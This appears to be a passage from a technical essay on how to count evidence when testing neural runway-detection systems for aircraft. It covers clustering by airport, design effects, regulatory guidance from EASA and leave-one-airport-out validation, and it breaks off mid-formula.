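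Suppose C is 20, which at nine minutes per approach comes to three hours of flying. With the variances above, A* is about 6.5. Visiting 20 airports for seven approaches each would cost slightly less than visiting 14 airports for 20 each, and would raise the effective sample size from 126 to 153. The gain is modest because the trips are expensive. Under this formula, flying dozens of landings at one airfield is an inefficient way to narrow the margin for other airfields, unless airports barely differ.

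A developer could also sort airports into groups by runway width and terrain, then draw from each group in proportion to its size. Survey designers often do this with villages, grouping them by region, for example. Kalton and colleagues show that the design effect then depends on a smaller ρ, which measures how alike the households of a village are compared with others in the same group. If grouping airports lowered ρ from 0.1 to 0.05, the ceiling for 14 airports would rise from 140 to 280 without extra flying. This works only for differences that the developer knows about and can look up before choosing airports.

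### When airports supply different numbers of images

Clusters in real collections vary in size, and large ones raise the design effect more than small ones lower it, so calculating it from the average cluster size gives too low a figure. Kalton and colleagues correct for this by replacing b with a weighted average, the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the sum of the sizes. In their example, five clusters have 10, 10, 20, 20 and 40 households. The plain average is 20 and the weighted average is 26. With ρ = 0.05, using the weighted average raises the design effect from 1.95 to 2.25.

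At airport scale the effect can be larger. If two of the 14 airports supplied 50,000 images each and the other 12 shared the remaining 100,000 equally, the weighted average cluster size would be about 29,000 instead of 14,000. At ρ = 0.1, the effective sample size would fall from 140 to about 69, so the 14 airports would estimate an average about as precisely as seven equally sampled ones.

The developer can get most of this back by computing the error at each airport and then averaging the 14 results with equal weights. Rutterford and colleagues describe the same approach for medical trials, where analysts reduce each clinic to a single number and then apply ordinary methods for independent data. They add that weights are needed when clinics differ greatly in size. But with thousands of images at every airport, sampling noise within an airport is tiny compared with the differences between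 airports, so equal weights are close to the best choice. The equally weighted average is the expected error at a randomly chosen airport, while an average over landings gives busy airports more influence, so the developer has to decide which of the two the claim is about.

### Margins of error from a few airports

These calculations took ρ as known, but the developer has to estimate the variation between airports from the same 14 airports, which are too few to estimate it precisely. If the airport averages follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation between airports runs from about 0.7 to 1.6 times the measured one. The variance could therefore be anywhere from about half to two and a half times the measured value, which makes the ceiling K/ρ uncertain by a factor of about five. Rutterford and colleagues report that estimates of ρ in medical trials often have similarly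 wide intervals, and that allowing for this leads to larger trials.

A cluster-robust margin of error is a standard way to avoid estimating ρ. It adds up the deviations from the overall average within each airport, squares the 14 totals, and computes the variance from those squares. Images from the same airport may depend on one another in any pattern, provided that different airports are independent. If every airport has the same number of images, the result is the same as treating the 14 airport averages as the data.

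This is sound when there are many clusters. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that with few clusters, the inferences may not be reliable at all. Statistical tests may reject true hypotheses far more often than they should, and a nominal 95% interval may contain the true value much more or much less than 95% of the time. A common correction is to use Student's t distribution, which allows for a standard deviation estimated from few values. With 14 airports, it widens a 95% interval by about 10%. At the failure chance in the FAA bound, it raises the multiplier from 5.8 to about 13, which more than doubles the margin. The correction relies on the airport averages following a bell curve, and 14 values are too few to test that well.

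A developer can also estimate how much the measured error might have varied by resampling the airports, a method called the cluster bootstrap. The developer draws 14 airports with replacement from the 14 in the test set, keeps all the images from each one drawn, and recomputes the average error. Some airports will appear two or three times, and about five will typically be missing. After several thousand repetitions, the spread of the recomputed averages serves as a margin of error. Whole airports must be drawn, because drawing individual frames would put frames from every airport into every resample, and the spread would reflect only the variation between frames. At ρ = 0.1, with 200,000 images, the margin would then be too narrow by a factor of about 38.

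MacKinnon and colleagues describe a related calculation, the cluster jackknife, which leaves out one cluster at a time and measures how much the estimate changes. For regression models, they recommend a more elaborate bootstrap that usually performs better than redrawing whole clusters. They find that bootstrap methods are often more reliable than large-sample formulas.

None of these methods provides information about airports unlike those in the sample. A resample never contains an airport worse than the worst one visited. If the system passed at all 14 airports, it also passes in every resample, so the bootstrap gives a margin of error of zero for the failure rate, which is wrong. For claims about rare bad airports, the developer needs bounds for pass-or-fail results.

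### What more images at the same airport are good for

The design effect describes how precisely a test set measures an average. People may want more images from known airports for other purposes, two of which are reasonable.

The first is training. A network needs to see runways from many distances and angles, in rain and haze, and with the sun low or behind, and it can see many of those conditions at a single airport. Balduzzi and colleagues attribute the false detections in their test flights, in which the system took something else for a runway, mostly to a lack of data and to a setting that favoured false alarms over missed runways. Their coverage analysis showed a need for more images in bad weather, which a crew could collect at the airports it already visits. Such images can improve the network even if they hardly change the effective size of a test set. Balduzzi and colleagues also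 altered their training images artificially to produce around 100 million examples. These alterations can vary the apparent light and viewing angle, but they add no real airports.

The second purpose is to search for rare failures. Suppose a fault, perhaps caused by an unusual reflection, appears in one image in 10,000 at any airport, independently of other images. A collection of 200,000 images would contain about 20 examples for engineers to study, whereas one image from each of the 14 airports would almost certainly contain none. For this fault ρ is practically zero, so the number of images is the right number to quote.

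If 5% of airports have some feature that causes the network to make errors, such as a taxiway laid out like a runway, a random sample of 14 airports will include none of them 49% of the time. More landings at the same 14 airports would not change that figure.

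## The case that the unit depends on which airports the claim covers

Two companies could test the same network on the same images and still need to report different sample sizes. An air taxi company that flies between six airfields wants to know how the network performs at those six, while a manufacturer that sells landing systems to private pilots wants to know how it performs wherever its customers land.

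On the third position, n depends on what would change if someone repeated the test. A repeat for the air taxi company would use the same six airfields on other days, so only the landings would be new, while a repeat for the manufacturer would use different airfields. So neither images nor airports are the right unit for both claims.

### Airports on a list

Suppose that a claim covers 14 named airports and that the developer has tested the network at all of them. The amount by which each airport's average error differs from the overall average is then a fixed fact about a place the developer has visited. No other airport could have turned up in the sample instead, so the variance between airports drops out of the margin of error. With A approaches at each of K airports and F independent frames in each approach, what remains is

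$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{approach}}}{KA} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{frame}}}{KAF}$$

The next table compares the effective sample size for a claim about a large population of airports with that for a claim about only these 14. It uses the invented variances from the case for counting airports: 0.1 between airports, 0.2 between approaches and 0.7 between frames.

| Approaches per airport | Independent frames per approach | Effective sample size, large population | Effective sample size, these 14 airports |
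|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 126 | 1,308 |
| 20 | 100 | 127 | 1,353 |
| 40 | 50 | 133 | 2,617 |

When a claim covers only a list of airports, doubling the approaches doubles the effective sample size, while extra frames still barely help. The approach is therefore the natural unit, and dozens of landings at one airfield provide useful evidence about that airfield.

An average over the list can still hide poor performance at one airport, and good performance at the other 13 doesn't help a pilot landing there. The developer therefore needs a separate claim for each airport, and all the claims should hold at once. If δ is the acceptable chance that at least one claim fails, each of the K claims can be allowed a δ/K chance of failing, because the chance that at least one fails is no more than the sum of the separate chances. Balduzzi and colleagues used the same method to divide a probability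 of one in ten million among twelve inequalities.

Say that an approach fails if the guidance leaves its tolerance at any point. If all A approaches at an airport succeed, the developer can state that the failure rate there is at most

$$1 - \left(\frac{\delta}{K}\right)^{1/A}$$

With δ at 5%, it takes 299 flawless approaches to show that fewer than 1% of approaches fail at a single airport. For a list of 14 airports, it takes 561 at each, or 7,854 in all, which is nearly 1,200 hours of flying at nine minutes per approach. Dividing δ by 14 less than doubles the number needed at each airport. Most of the increase comes from having to start again at every airport, since a good record at Sebastian is no evidence about Vero Beach in this kind of claim.

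The arithmetic also changes which data collections look good. Airbus's training images come from 230 approaches at 95 airports, a spread that suits claims about unseen airports. As a test set, they would offer two or three approaches per airport, and two flawless approaches can only rule out failure rates above 78% at that airport. Daedalean's 25 landings on a single Florida runway, if all had succeeded, would rule out failure rates above 11% for that runway.

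Even 11% is optimistic, because the formula assumes the 25 landings are independent. Daedalean's crew made them in at most three flights, so many of the landings shared the same sun and weather. To support a claim for the whole year, an operator needs approaches spread across it. If errors depend mostly on the day's conditions, the number of different days matters more than the number of landings.

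How low a failure rate the developer has to show depends on whether a pilot or the aircraft itself is flying. When the system only advises a pilot who can see the runway, Balduzzi and colleagues class unannounced wrong guidance as a major rather than catastrophic failure, because they assume the pilot will notice and correct it. For an aircraft that lands itself, ruling out a failure rate above one in a million would take about three million flawless approaches even at a single airport, so counting approaches alone can't support such a claim.

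The errors that most worry people who treat the airport as the unit of evidence are easier to catch and fix when the claim covers only listed airports. One landing at a listed airport would be enough to reveal a mistake like the wrong runway width at Vero Beach, and someone could correct the database before the system went into service. The network may also train on images from every listed airport, as long as the test approaches stay out of training.

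But a repainted threshold, a new hangar or a felled row of trees can change how a runway looks, and images from earlier approaches then no longer match it. The developer has to say which changes would require new test flights.

A developer could also misuse a list by testing 20 airports, dropping the six with the worst results and claiming success at the remaining 14. The separate claims would still be valid if the developer divided δ by 20, the number of airports tested, which raises the requirement from 561 approaches per airport to 597. That correction would not fix a claim about the average over the 14, because dropping the worst results makes that average look better than it is.

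A claim about a list of airports does not cover airports the company adds later. If the list includes airports that nobody has tested, they are unseen, and part of the variance between airports again adds to the claim's uncertainty.

### Airports described by their attributes

Most developers want to make a broader claim without promising success everywhere. They might limit it to airports with paved runways 18 to 45 metres wide and standard markings, in farmland or on the coast. Some of the variation between airports may come from these attributes. For example, a network may do worse on narrow runways, and in much the same way at each one. The developer can then measure this effect and allow for it.

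The error model from the case for counting airports gave each airport a single deviation, a_i. Here that deviation splits into a part that the attributes predict and a part that they don't:

$$a_i = b_1 x_{i1} + \dots + b_p x_{ip} + r_i$$

The x's are airport i's attributes, such as its runway width, and the b's measure how strongly each attribute affects the error. The residual r_i is whatever remains peculiar to the airport. If the attributes explain a share q of the variance between airports, two images from one airport have a residual correlation of

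$$\rho_{\text{res}} = \frac{(1-q)\,\rho}{1 - q\rho}$$

Suppose ρ = 0.2 and the attributes explain three quarters of the variance between airports. If the total variance is 1, the variance between airports falls from 0.2 to 0.05, while the variance within airports stays at 0.8. The residual correlation is then 0.05/0.85, or about 0.06. With no extra flights, the ceiling on the effective sample size, K/ρ, rises from 5K to 17K. For 14 airports, it rises from 70 to 238.

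The two ceilings are not quite on the same scale, because the second counts images whose errors vary less, so the margin of error is easier to compare. With plenty of images from each airport, the variance of the average falls from 0.2/K to 0.05/K, which halves the margin. Getting the same improvement by flying to more airports would take four times as many.

These figures assume the developer knows the b's. In practice, the developer has to estimate them from the same K airports, and 14,000 images of one runway give only one runway width. Suppose the airport deviations and the attributes roughly follow bell curves, and the developer knows how common each attribute is in the target population. Estimating p of the b's then multiplies the remaining variance, on average, by (K − 2)/(K − p − 2). The table assumes the attributes truly explain three quarters of the variation between airports, and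 shows the variance of the average as a share of what it would be without any attributes.

| Numbers fitted (p) | 14 airports | 95 airports | 260 airports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.26 |

A simple description of an airport can take nine numbers. Runway width and length take one each. Three kinds of marking take two, because one kind serves as the baseline, and six kinds of terrain take five for the same reason. These four ordinary attributes use up the developer's whole gain with 14 airports, but almost none of it with 95.

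A small sample also makes it hard to know what q is. If a developer fits nine attributes unrelated to the errors to the average errors at 14 airports, the attributes will still appear to explain 9/13 of the variation on average, or 69%. A report that attributes explain "about 70%" of the differences between 14 airports may therefore reflect no real relationship. The developer can guard against this by choosing one or two attributes before looking at the errors, or by checking the fitted pattern at airports not used to fit it.

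Attributes stay in the residual unless someone records them for every airport. Examples are the wrong width in the database at Vero Beach and a tree that hides a corner. Balduzzi and colleagues accept that some properties of a place, such as the possible surroundings of a runway, are hard to describe with explicit parameters. They suggest that capturing these properties may require more advanced techniques, perhaps using additional images that don't need costly labelling.

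Attributes also help only within the range the developer sampled. Daedalean's data lack very wide runways and deserts, so a pattern fitted to them would produce a number for a 60-metre runway in Arizona that no measurement supports. Balduzzi and colleagues say developers must fill both gaps in future. Until then, a developer could leave very wide runways and deserts out of the claim, which would lose it some customers but require no extra flights.

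A developer who uses attributes therefore still counts airports, though each airport may provide more evidence. Someone who counts images assumes that the listed conditions account for everything, which is the special case where the residual is zero. The developer needs a good number of airports to measure whether a real runway network comes close to that.

### Completeness, representativeness and the coverage ratio

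European regulators have built much of their approach around attributes. The data objectives in EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* include a framework for making training and verification data sets complete and representative. EASA has applied the guidelines only partially in its worked examples, which include the Daedalean landing system.

Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, explain that EASA distinguishes the operational domain, which gives the conditions for the whole system, from the operational design domain, which gives them in finer detail for the component that contains the neural network. The developer uses the attributes and ranges in the operational design domain to decide what data to collect, then checks the data against them. EASA sets these objectives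 without prescribing tools or methods, so Werner and colleagues propose their own table format and sequence of steps.

They try their method on a system that warns pilots of mid-air collisions, in which neural networks compress a very large set of precalculated advice. This is an easier problem than finding runways because the precalculated advice contains the right answer for each situation, so the developer can compare the network with it directly. Nobody has a similar table of all the runways as a camera would see them. The collision problem also has no trees or worn paint that the list of parameters could leave out.

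Data are complete if they include every part of the domain, and representative if the proportions also match those of real operations. Balduzzi and colleagues treat representativeness as the stronger requirement and say that a production-level analysis should estimate the operating distribution and then check the data against it. They did not do this in their study, but they did calculate the coverage ratio, a simple measure of completeness.

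To compute the ratio, they divide the range of each continuous parameter into n equal intervals. Together with any parameters that take only a few discrete values, such as the season, these intervals cut the domain into cells. With m continuous parameters and discrete parameters D₁ to D_p, the number of cells is

$$n^m \cdot |D_1| \cdot |D_2| \cdots |D_p|$$

where |D| is the number of values that a discrete parameter can take. The coverage ratio is the share of cells that contain at least one image. For the aircraft's position, Balduzzi and colleagues computed it for every n from 1 to 10. At n = 1 there is only one cell, so the ratio is 100% for any data set at all. The figure of about 70% of 1,000 cells is the result at n = 10. A developer who quotes a coverage ratio without the number of cells has told the regulator very little.

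Counting images is reasonable for position, because a crew can fly a steep approach at any airfield and one image is enough to show that the data include that position. But the ratio pools all the airports. If the steep approaches all came from Buochs and the shallow ones from Florida, the data couldn't show whether a mistake on a steep approach came from the angle or from Buochs.

The difficulty is greater for attributes of the place itself. Balduzzi and colleagues show runway surroundings in a histogram that counts frames by type of background, and a frame can appear under more than one type. Plains and water often occur together around Florida's airfields, for example, so a frame showing both would add to both bars. A tall bar for water might mean that the crew visited a dozen coastal airports or flew many circuits at one. To judge what the data show about other coastal airports, a reader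 would need the number of airports that contributed to each bar.

Suppose instead that a developer makes cells out of three classes of runway width, three of length and six of terrain, which gives 54. If each airport has one runway and one type of terrain, 14 airports can fill at most 14 cells, or 26%, no matter how many images they supply. Ninety-five airports could fill them all, but a cell with only one airport is still weak evidence. If the only desert airport in the collection gives poor results, the developer can't tell whether the cause is the desert or something about that airport. To begin separating the two, the developer needs at least two airports per cell, or 108 in total. The developer can reduce that number by using fewer classes, or by assuming that width and terrain affect the errors separately, but that assumption needs checking.

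### Whether the 2026 rules name a unit

It remains unclear which count a regulator would accept. EASA is writing binding requirements based on the second issue of the guidance. Its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, is dated 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026), and comments closed in March 2026. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), the proposal was still awaiting EASA's responses in September, and a second proposal is to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

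The conference paper includes questions that authorities might ask applicants, such as how they selected and labelled their data sets and whether the data are representative. It does not say whether to judge representativeness by images, approaches or airports. That is unsurprising in a general framework. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade article, describes the requirements in NPA 2025-07 as independent of technology, and the same rules have to cover maintenance tools and air traffic control, where airports may not matter. A unit of evidence for runway perception would fit more naturally in the second proposal or in guidance for a particular product.

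EASA also funded research on the question through its Machine Learning Application Approval project, MLEAP. The project studied practical methods for assessing generalization, the completeness and representativeness of data, and robustness, which EASA calls central to making assurance practicable. EASA (2026) has also proposed a third issue of its guidance, which would extend it to advanced automation, including operations with no human present. Comments were due by 12 August 2026.

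Industry is writing its own standard alongside the regulators. Committees of EUROCAE, a European standards body, and SAE International, its US-based counterpart, are drafting it jointly as ED-324 and ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft from August to mid-September 2025, when SAE International & EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) moved the target to the third quarter. It also reported extensive comments from industry and close agreement on the technical content after the committee had worked through them. NPA 2025-07 refers to the draft, so the standard could become a recognised way of meeting EASA's requirements.

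The quarter ended with no publication notice among the September items in *NEWSblog September 2026* (Taylor, 2026), though the page lists only a few. If the final text asks for representative data without saying what the data should represent, a developer with 200,000 images from 14 airports could still choose whichever number looks better.

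## How much worse runway perception gets at unseen airports

If a network performs about equally well at every airport, ρ is close to zero and counting images instead of airports does little harm. Balduzzi and colleagues tested part of this in the project that produced the FAA bound, and found much larger errors on runways with no images in the training data.

### Held-out frames, approaches and runways

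The six validation sets behind that result differ in what they held out of training. Two contain random frames, one set real and the other from a collection of more than 30,000 computer-generated images. Three contain whole landings at Buochs in Switzerland, Brno in the Czech Republic and Valkaria in Florida, but other landings at those airports stayed in the training set. The sixth contains landings on runways that supplied no training images.

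The table shows the median and 95th-percentile errors in locating the runway threshold after the network had trained on 27 million samples, most of them altered copies. The last column is the share of errors smaller than the standard deviation that the network predicted. If the predicted standard deviations were accurate and the errors normally distributed, that share would be 68%.

| Validation set | Median error (pixels) | 95th percentile (pixels) | Within one predicted standard deviation |
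|---|---|---|---|
| Random computer-generated frames | 0.8 | 7.1 | 87% |
| Random real frames | 1.6 | 18.3 | 76% |
| Held-out approaches, Buochs | 1.1 | 31.9 | 80% |
| Held-out approaches, Valkaria | 1.8 | 12.9 | 63% |
| Held-out approaches, Brno | 5.8 | 51.6 | 28% |
| Excluded runways | 17.3 | 312.5 | 27% |

The median error on the excluded runways is about 11 times that on random real frames, and the 95th percentile error is 17 times as large. The network sees a crop of only 128 by 128 pixels, so these errors are presumably measured on the full camera image of 3,000 by 4,096 pixels.

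The network's uncertainty estimates did not grow as much as its errors. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, a share of 27% means that they spread about 2.9 times as widely as the network predicted. The FAA bound allows for a spread of up to 5 times the prediction, so it could cover this. But the spread reported alongside the bound for the same output is 0.73 times the prediction, about a quarter of 2.9.

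The mean and spread that Balduzzi and colleagues published would put about 82% of threshold errors within one predicted standard deviation, but the six sets in the table average 60%. Part of the difference probably comes from the runway they left out of the bound because its errors were biased. Further training, or the way they combined the four copies of the network, may also account for some of it. The omitted runway probably belonged to the excluded set, since they explain its bias by referring to their plot of errors on unseen runways.

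In that plot, the errors vary more than on familiar runways, and their medians are shifted away from zero. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the network "memorized some aspects of the runways in the training set". They recommend collecting images of more runways, simplifying the network or altering the training images more aggressively.

Memorization is a likely cause, but the excluded runways may also have been harder to read, with fainter paint or more trees. To separate the two, a developer would train a second network with some landings from those runways included, then test both networks on other landings there. Any improvement would measure how much training on those runways helps, and the second network's remaining errors would measure how difficult the runways are.

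Having training images from an airport does not guarantee good results there. The training set included other landings at Brno, yet the median error at Brno was five times that at Buochs, and the uncertainty estimates were about as poor as on the excluded runways.

An approach yields about 540 frames, so the 2,000 images in each set amount to fewer than four approaches, unless the researchers kept only some of the frames. The excluded set may therefore cover only a few runways, and the poor result at Brno may partly reflect the light on one day. Some excluded runways may also share an airport with a training runway, so the errors could be larger at an entirely new airport.

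### What the larger errors do to the guidance

Error grew more for some of the six outputs than for others. Between random real frames and excluded runways, the median error rose from 1.6 to 16.8 pixels for the vertical position of the vanishing point and from 0.6 to 2.9 pixels for its horizontal position. It rose from 0.4 to 1.7 degrees for the left-right angle and from 0.6 to 1.0 degrees for the bisector angle.

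A pilot cares about the resulting error in the aircraft's position. Balduzzi and colleagues calculated how strongly small errors in each output affect the computed position, for an aircraft 500 metres to 3 kilometres from a runway 30 metres wide. Within a kilometre, with the aircraft lined up, these errors barely change the computed distance, altitude and glide slope. Farther out, errors in the left-right angle matter more. They distort the altitude when the aircraft is high and distant, and the lateral position when it is well off the centreline.

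On the excluded runways, only 22% of left-right errors fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 78% on random frames. The researchers single out this result for further analysis. Their calculation applies only to small errors, so it can't show the effect of a 300-pixel error.

### Seven approaches to Vero Beach

The March 2021 flight tests gave more favourable results. The aircraft made seven approaches at Vero Beach, which had supplied no training images. Three were to runway 12R and four to the parallel runway 12L. The system performed well on all three approaches to 12R, despite severe sun glare and, on one of them, deliberately sharp turns. In AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA* (2022), Luuk van Dijk said the system had detected a runway outside the training set from almost 5 kilometres away, farther than the 2 nautical miles (3.7 kilometres)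 at which its specification starts.

On two of the four approaches to 12L, the system gave no guidance because its uncertainty was very high. The detector found several runways, including a parallel one that came into view first, and the system never locked onto the right one. Giving no guidance is much safer than giving wrong guidance. Balduzzi and colleagues say a production version would ask the pilot to confirm the runway.

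On the same day, the system guided all four approaches to Sebastian's runway 10, with only brief interruptions during deliberate manoeuvres. It had trained on 25 approaches to that runway. These 11 approaches are too few to establish a difference between the airports. If two failures were distributed at random among them, both would occur at Vero Beach 38% of the time. But a parallel runway is permanent, so more approaches there would meet the same difficulty.

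The flights and the table also measure different things. The table shows how closely the network's output on single frames matched hand-marked images, while the flight system smoothed its estimates over time. The flight comparison used GPS, with an assumed uncertainty of 10 metres, so small guidance errors would not have shown up.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish between images that differ from the training data and images on which the model fails. Drawing on earlier work, they point out that a model can succeed on unfamiliar images and fail on familiar ones. Runway 12R and Brno seem to be examples of these two cases. A monitor that only flags unfamiliar airports would therefore reject some good guidance and miss some bad guidance.

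### Studies from other groups

Measuring the gap directly requires testing one network both at airports it trained on and at airports it didn't. Lindén, Tagebrand and colleagues did this with simulated images in *Curating Datasets for Visual Runway Detection* (2021). They took aircraft positions from recorded landings at Lisbon and rendered 8,000 images there in the flight simulator X-Plane. They trained runway detectors on Lisbon alone, then changed one condition at a time: the time of day, the cloud cover, the aircraft's roll, pitch or yaw, and the airport.

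Lindén and colleagues scored the detectors by average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses runways, raises false alarms or draws its boxes loosely. Changing the airport lowered the score far more than changing the clouds, lighting or aircraft attitude. The score fell sharply at Paris-Orly, and to a fraction of the Lisbon score at Hamad International in Qatar. The researchers conclude that the airport is the most important thing to vary in a training set.

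This supports counting airports, but it is an extreme case. A network trained at one airport can't learn from its training data which runway features stay the same elsewhere. The drop after training on 14 or 95 airports should be smaller, but the experiment can't show by how much.

More recent studies train on many airports and test on new ones, but they don't also test at familiar airports. In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (Chigot, Wilson and colleagues, 2025), researchers from Airbus and a French aerospace university trained a detector on 1,000 real images from 19 US airports. They kept the set small because images of the same airport tended to be quite similar. On 200 daytime images from eight other airports, the detector's average precision (AP) was 58.6.

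Adding 10,000 simulated images from 199 airports, none of them among the eight, raised the score to 65.3. That fits the idea that a variety of airports helps, but the simulated images also provided ten times as many examples, and their labels were exact, while the real labels were generated automatically from GPS positions and contained some errors. A run with 10,000 simulated images of only the original 19 airports would have shown how much the extra airports contributed.

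Chigot and colleagues also tested the detector at night. The version trained on real daytime images fell from 58.6 to 15.2 at the same eight airports, and simulated night images raised the best score to 43.8. Night is a condition that a developer can list and sample, so this drop favours the view that attributes explain much of the error. But night and a new airport are separate problems, and a detector can face both at once.

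Their score of 58.6 is about 20 points lower than that of Lindén and colleagues, who trained the same type of detector on seven real landing videos from Stockholm Skavsta, tested it on another video from the same airport, and averaged 78.5 over repeated splits. The two groups used different cameras, labels and numbers of images, so nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from testing at an unseen airport.

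Tests on computer-generated images suggest that finding a runway at a new airport is easier than outlining it precisely. Bougacha and colleagues trained on half of their 260 airports and tested on the rest. They report an AP of 97 when a predicted box needs to overlap the true one by only half, and 70 when they average over stricter overlap requirements. Their images show major commercial airports in clear weather. A detector trained only on X-Plane images did well on those and poorly on images from other rendering tools, so a gap measured in one simulator may partly reflect how that simulator draws runways.

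Fritsch and colleagues tested on real images from ten new airports. Their network accurately placed at least three corners or lines, the minimum needed to calculate position, in 99.3% of images, against 71.3% for a network that located only corners. The remaining 0.7% is about five of the 683 images. The pooled figure does not show whether all five come from one airport, which would matter a great deal to pilots who land there. The paper reports a main AP of 55.7 with a spread of 0.8 points, but that spread is the variation between three training runs, all tested on the same ten airports. Testing at another ten airports might change the score by much more.

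### Estimating ρ from a table of airports

A table with one row per test airport would settle much of this. Each row needs the number of images, the average error ē_i and the variance s_i² of the errors at that airport. With K airports and m images at each, the developer calculates two quantities:

$$\mathrm{MSB} = \frac{m}{K-1}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(\bar e_i - \bar e)^2, \qquad \mathrm{MSW} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}s_i^2$$

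MSB, the mean square between airports, measures how far the airport averages lie from the overall average ē. MSW, the mean square within airports, is the average variance among images of the same airport. If airports did not differ and the images were independent, the two would be about equal, because averages of m images still vary by chance. Any excess of MSB over MSW estimates m times the variance between airports, so

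$$\hat\rho = \frac{\mathrm{MSB}-\mathrm{MSW}}{\mathrm{MSB}+(m-1)\,\mathrm{MSW}}$$

A negative result means that the data show no difference between airports, and analysts usually replace it with zero.

The results for Buochs, Valkaria and Brno form a tiny table of this kind. Give each image a score of 1 if its error lies within one predicted standard deviation and 0 otherwise. For the threshold, the airfield averages are 0.80, 0.63 and 0.28. When a share p of the images score 1, the variance within the airfield is p(1 − p). With 2,000 images at each, MSB is about 141, MSW is about 0.2, and the estimate of ρ is 0.26. The same calculation for all six outputs gives:

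| Output | Buochs | Valkaria | Brno | Estimated ρ | Largest effective sample size with 14 airports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing point, horizontal | 84% | 70% | 89% | 0.06 | 230 |
| Vanishing point, vertical | 81% | 54% | 23% | 0.30 | 46 |
| Inclination angle | 69% | 85% | 93% | 0.10 | 140 |
| Left-right angle | 77% | 75% | 42% | 0.16 | 88 |
| Bisector angle | 82% | 88% | 96% | 0.05 | 290 |
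| Threshold | 80% | 63% | 28% | 0.26 | 54 |

These estimates differ about sixfold between outputs, and even the lowest would reduce 200,000 images to an effective sample size of about 290. They depend little on the similarity of neighbouring frames, since keeping only one frame in 18 would still give about 0.26 for the threshold. Treating the excluded runways as a fourth airfield doesn't change that figure either.

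Three airfields are too few to determine ρ. If airfield averages follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the threshold runs from about 0.09 to 0.93. Each set may also contain only about four landings, so some of the difference between airfields may come from differences between days. The score measures whether the uncertainty estimates were right, so an airfield with large errors can still score well if the network predicted them. All of these airfields also have training images, so to support a claim about unseen airports, the developer would need the same table from airports without any.

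Clusters of people tend to differ less from one another than these airfields do. For four of the six runway outputs, ρ is higher than in any of the breastfeeding trials, where it was at most 0.07.

Street scenes are closer to runways. Lindén and colleagues tested a car detector on cities left out of its training set, rotating through 21 cities, and obtained an average AP of 45.4. They obtained 63.0 on another collection, which they split at random rather than by place. They did not test the first detector on new images from its training cities, so the difference may come from the collections themselves. Most runway studies also lack such a test.

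Fritsch et al., Chigot et al. and Bougacha et al. all pool their results across airports. They already know which airport each image shows, so they could add a per-airport table without further flights. Airbus withheld some of its data for confidentiality, but the table could use letters instead of airport names. If ten test airports gave the same estimate of 0.26, the 95% interval would narrow to roughly 0.14 to 0.54. Adding a row for each approach would let readers separate the effect of the airport from the effect of the day.

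## What leaving airports out of training measures

A developer with images from 14 airports can fill in all 14 rows of such a table without testing any network at an airport it trained on. The method, leave-one-airport-out testing, needs more computing but no more flying:

1. Write down the recipe, meaning everything that turns a set of images into a trained network: its design, its settings, the artificial alterations to the images and the rule for when to stop training.
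2. Set aside every image from airport 1 and train a new network on the other K − 1 airports.
3. Run that network on the images from airport 1 and record its average error there, L₁.
4. Do the same for every other airport, with a new network each time.
5. Average the K results to get L̄.
6. Train one last network on all K airports. This is the network that goes into the aircraft.

Step 4 needs a new network because one kept from the previous round would already have trained on the next test airport.

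### The recipe and the network that flies

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, distinguish two quantities that people often confuse. The prediction error, PE, belongs to one trained network and is its average error on new cases. The expected prediction error, EPE, belongs to the recipe and is the average PE of all the networks that the recipe might produce from different training samples. Their subject is ordinary cross-validation, which splits independent examples into K groups and tests on each in turn. If airports take the place of examples, and the developer drew them at random from the target population, then

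$$\mathbb{E}[\bar L] = \mathrm{EPE}(K-1)$$

In words, the average estimates the error, at a new airport, of networks trained by this recipe on K − 1 airports.

Suppose a training recipe usually produces networks with an error rate of 2% at new airports, but one network in ten relies on a peculiarity of its training airports and has an error rate of 8%. The EPE, averaged over networks, is then 2.6%, and leave-one-airport-out testing estimates that figure. The network in the aircraft has an error rate of either 2% or 8%, and nobody can use the airports in the collection to find out which, because the network trained on all of them.

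Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, say that testing a fixed predictor may be enough for people who want to deploy it, while research papers mostly study the learning algorithm. A company applying for approval of a landing system belongs to the first group. O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, make a similar distinction, citing a 2024 result by Bates and colleagues that cross-validation estimates how a model trained on a random sample performs, not how one particular fitted model performs.

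Each tested network was trained on one airport fewer than the final network, which usually makes the estimate slightly pessimistic. The missing airport is 7% of the total when K is 14 and 1% when K is 95.

Flying one of the 14 networks doesn't close the gap, because each was tested on only one unseen airport. Averaging the outputs of all 14 doesn't work either, because every airport in the collection was used to train 13 of them.

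The gap is small if the recipe is stable, meaning it produces much the same network whichever airports it trains on. The 0.8-point spread between the three training runs of Fritsch and colleagues measures only part of the instability, because all three used the same 95 training airports. A developer with a few spare airports could test all 14 networks on them. If the networks' errors agreed closely, their average would be a good guide to the last network too.

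### Scores that share their training data

The 14 scores are not independent, because any two of the 14 networks share 12 of their 13 training airports, and each trained on the airport where the other was tested. Dividing the standard deviation of the scores by √14 therefore doesn't give a correct standard error.

Bengio and Grandvalet work out what this does to the variance. With one airport per group, their formula reduces to

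$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar L) = \frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\gamma$$

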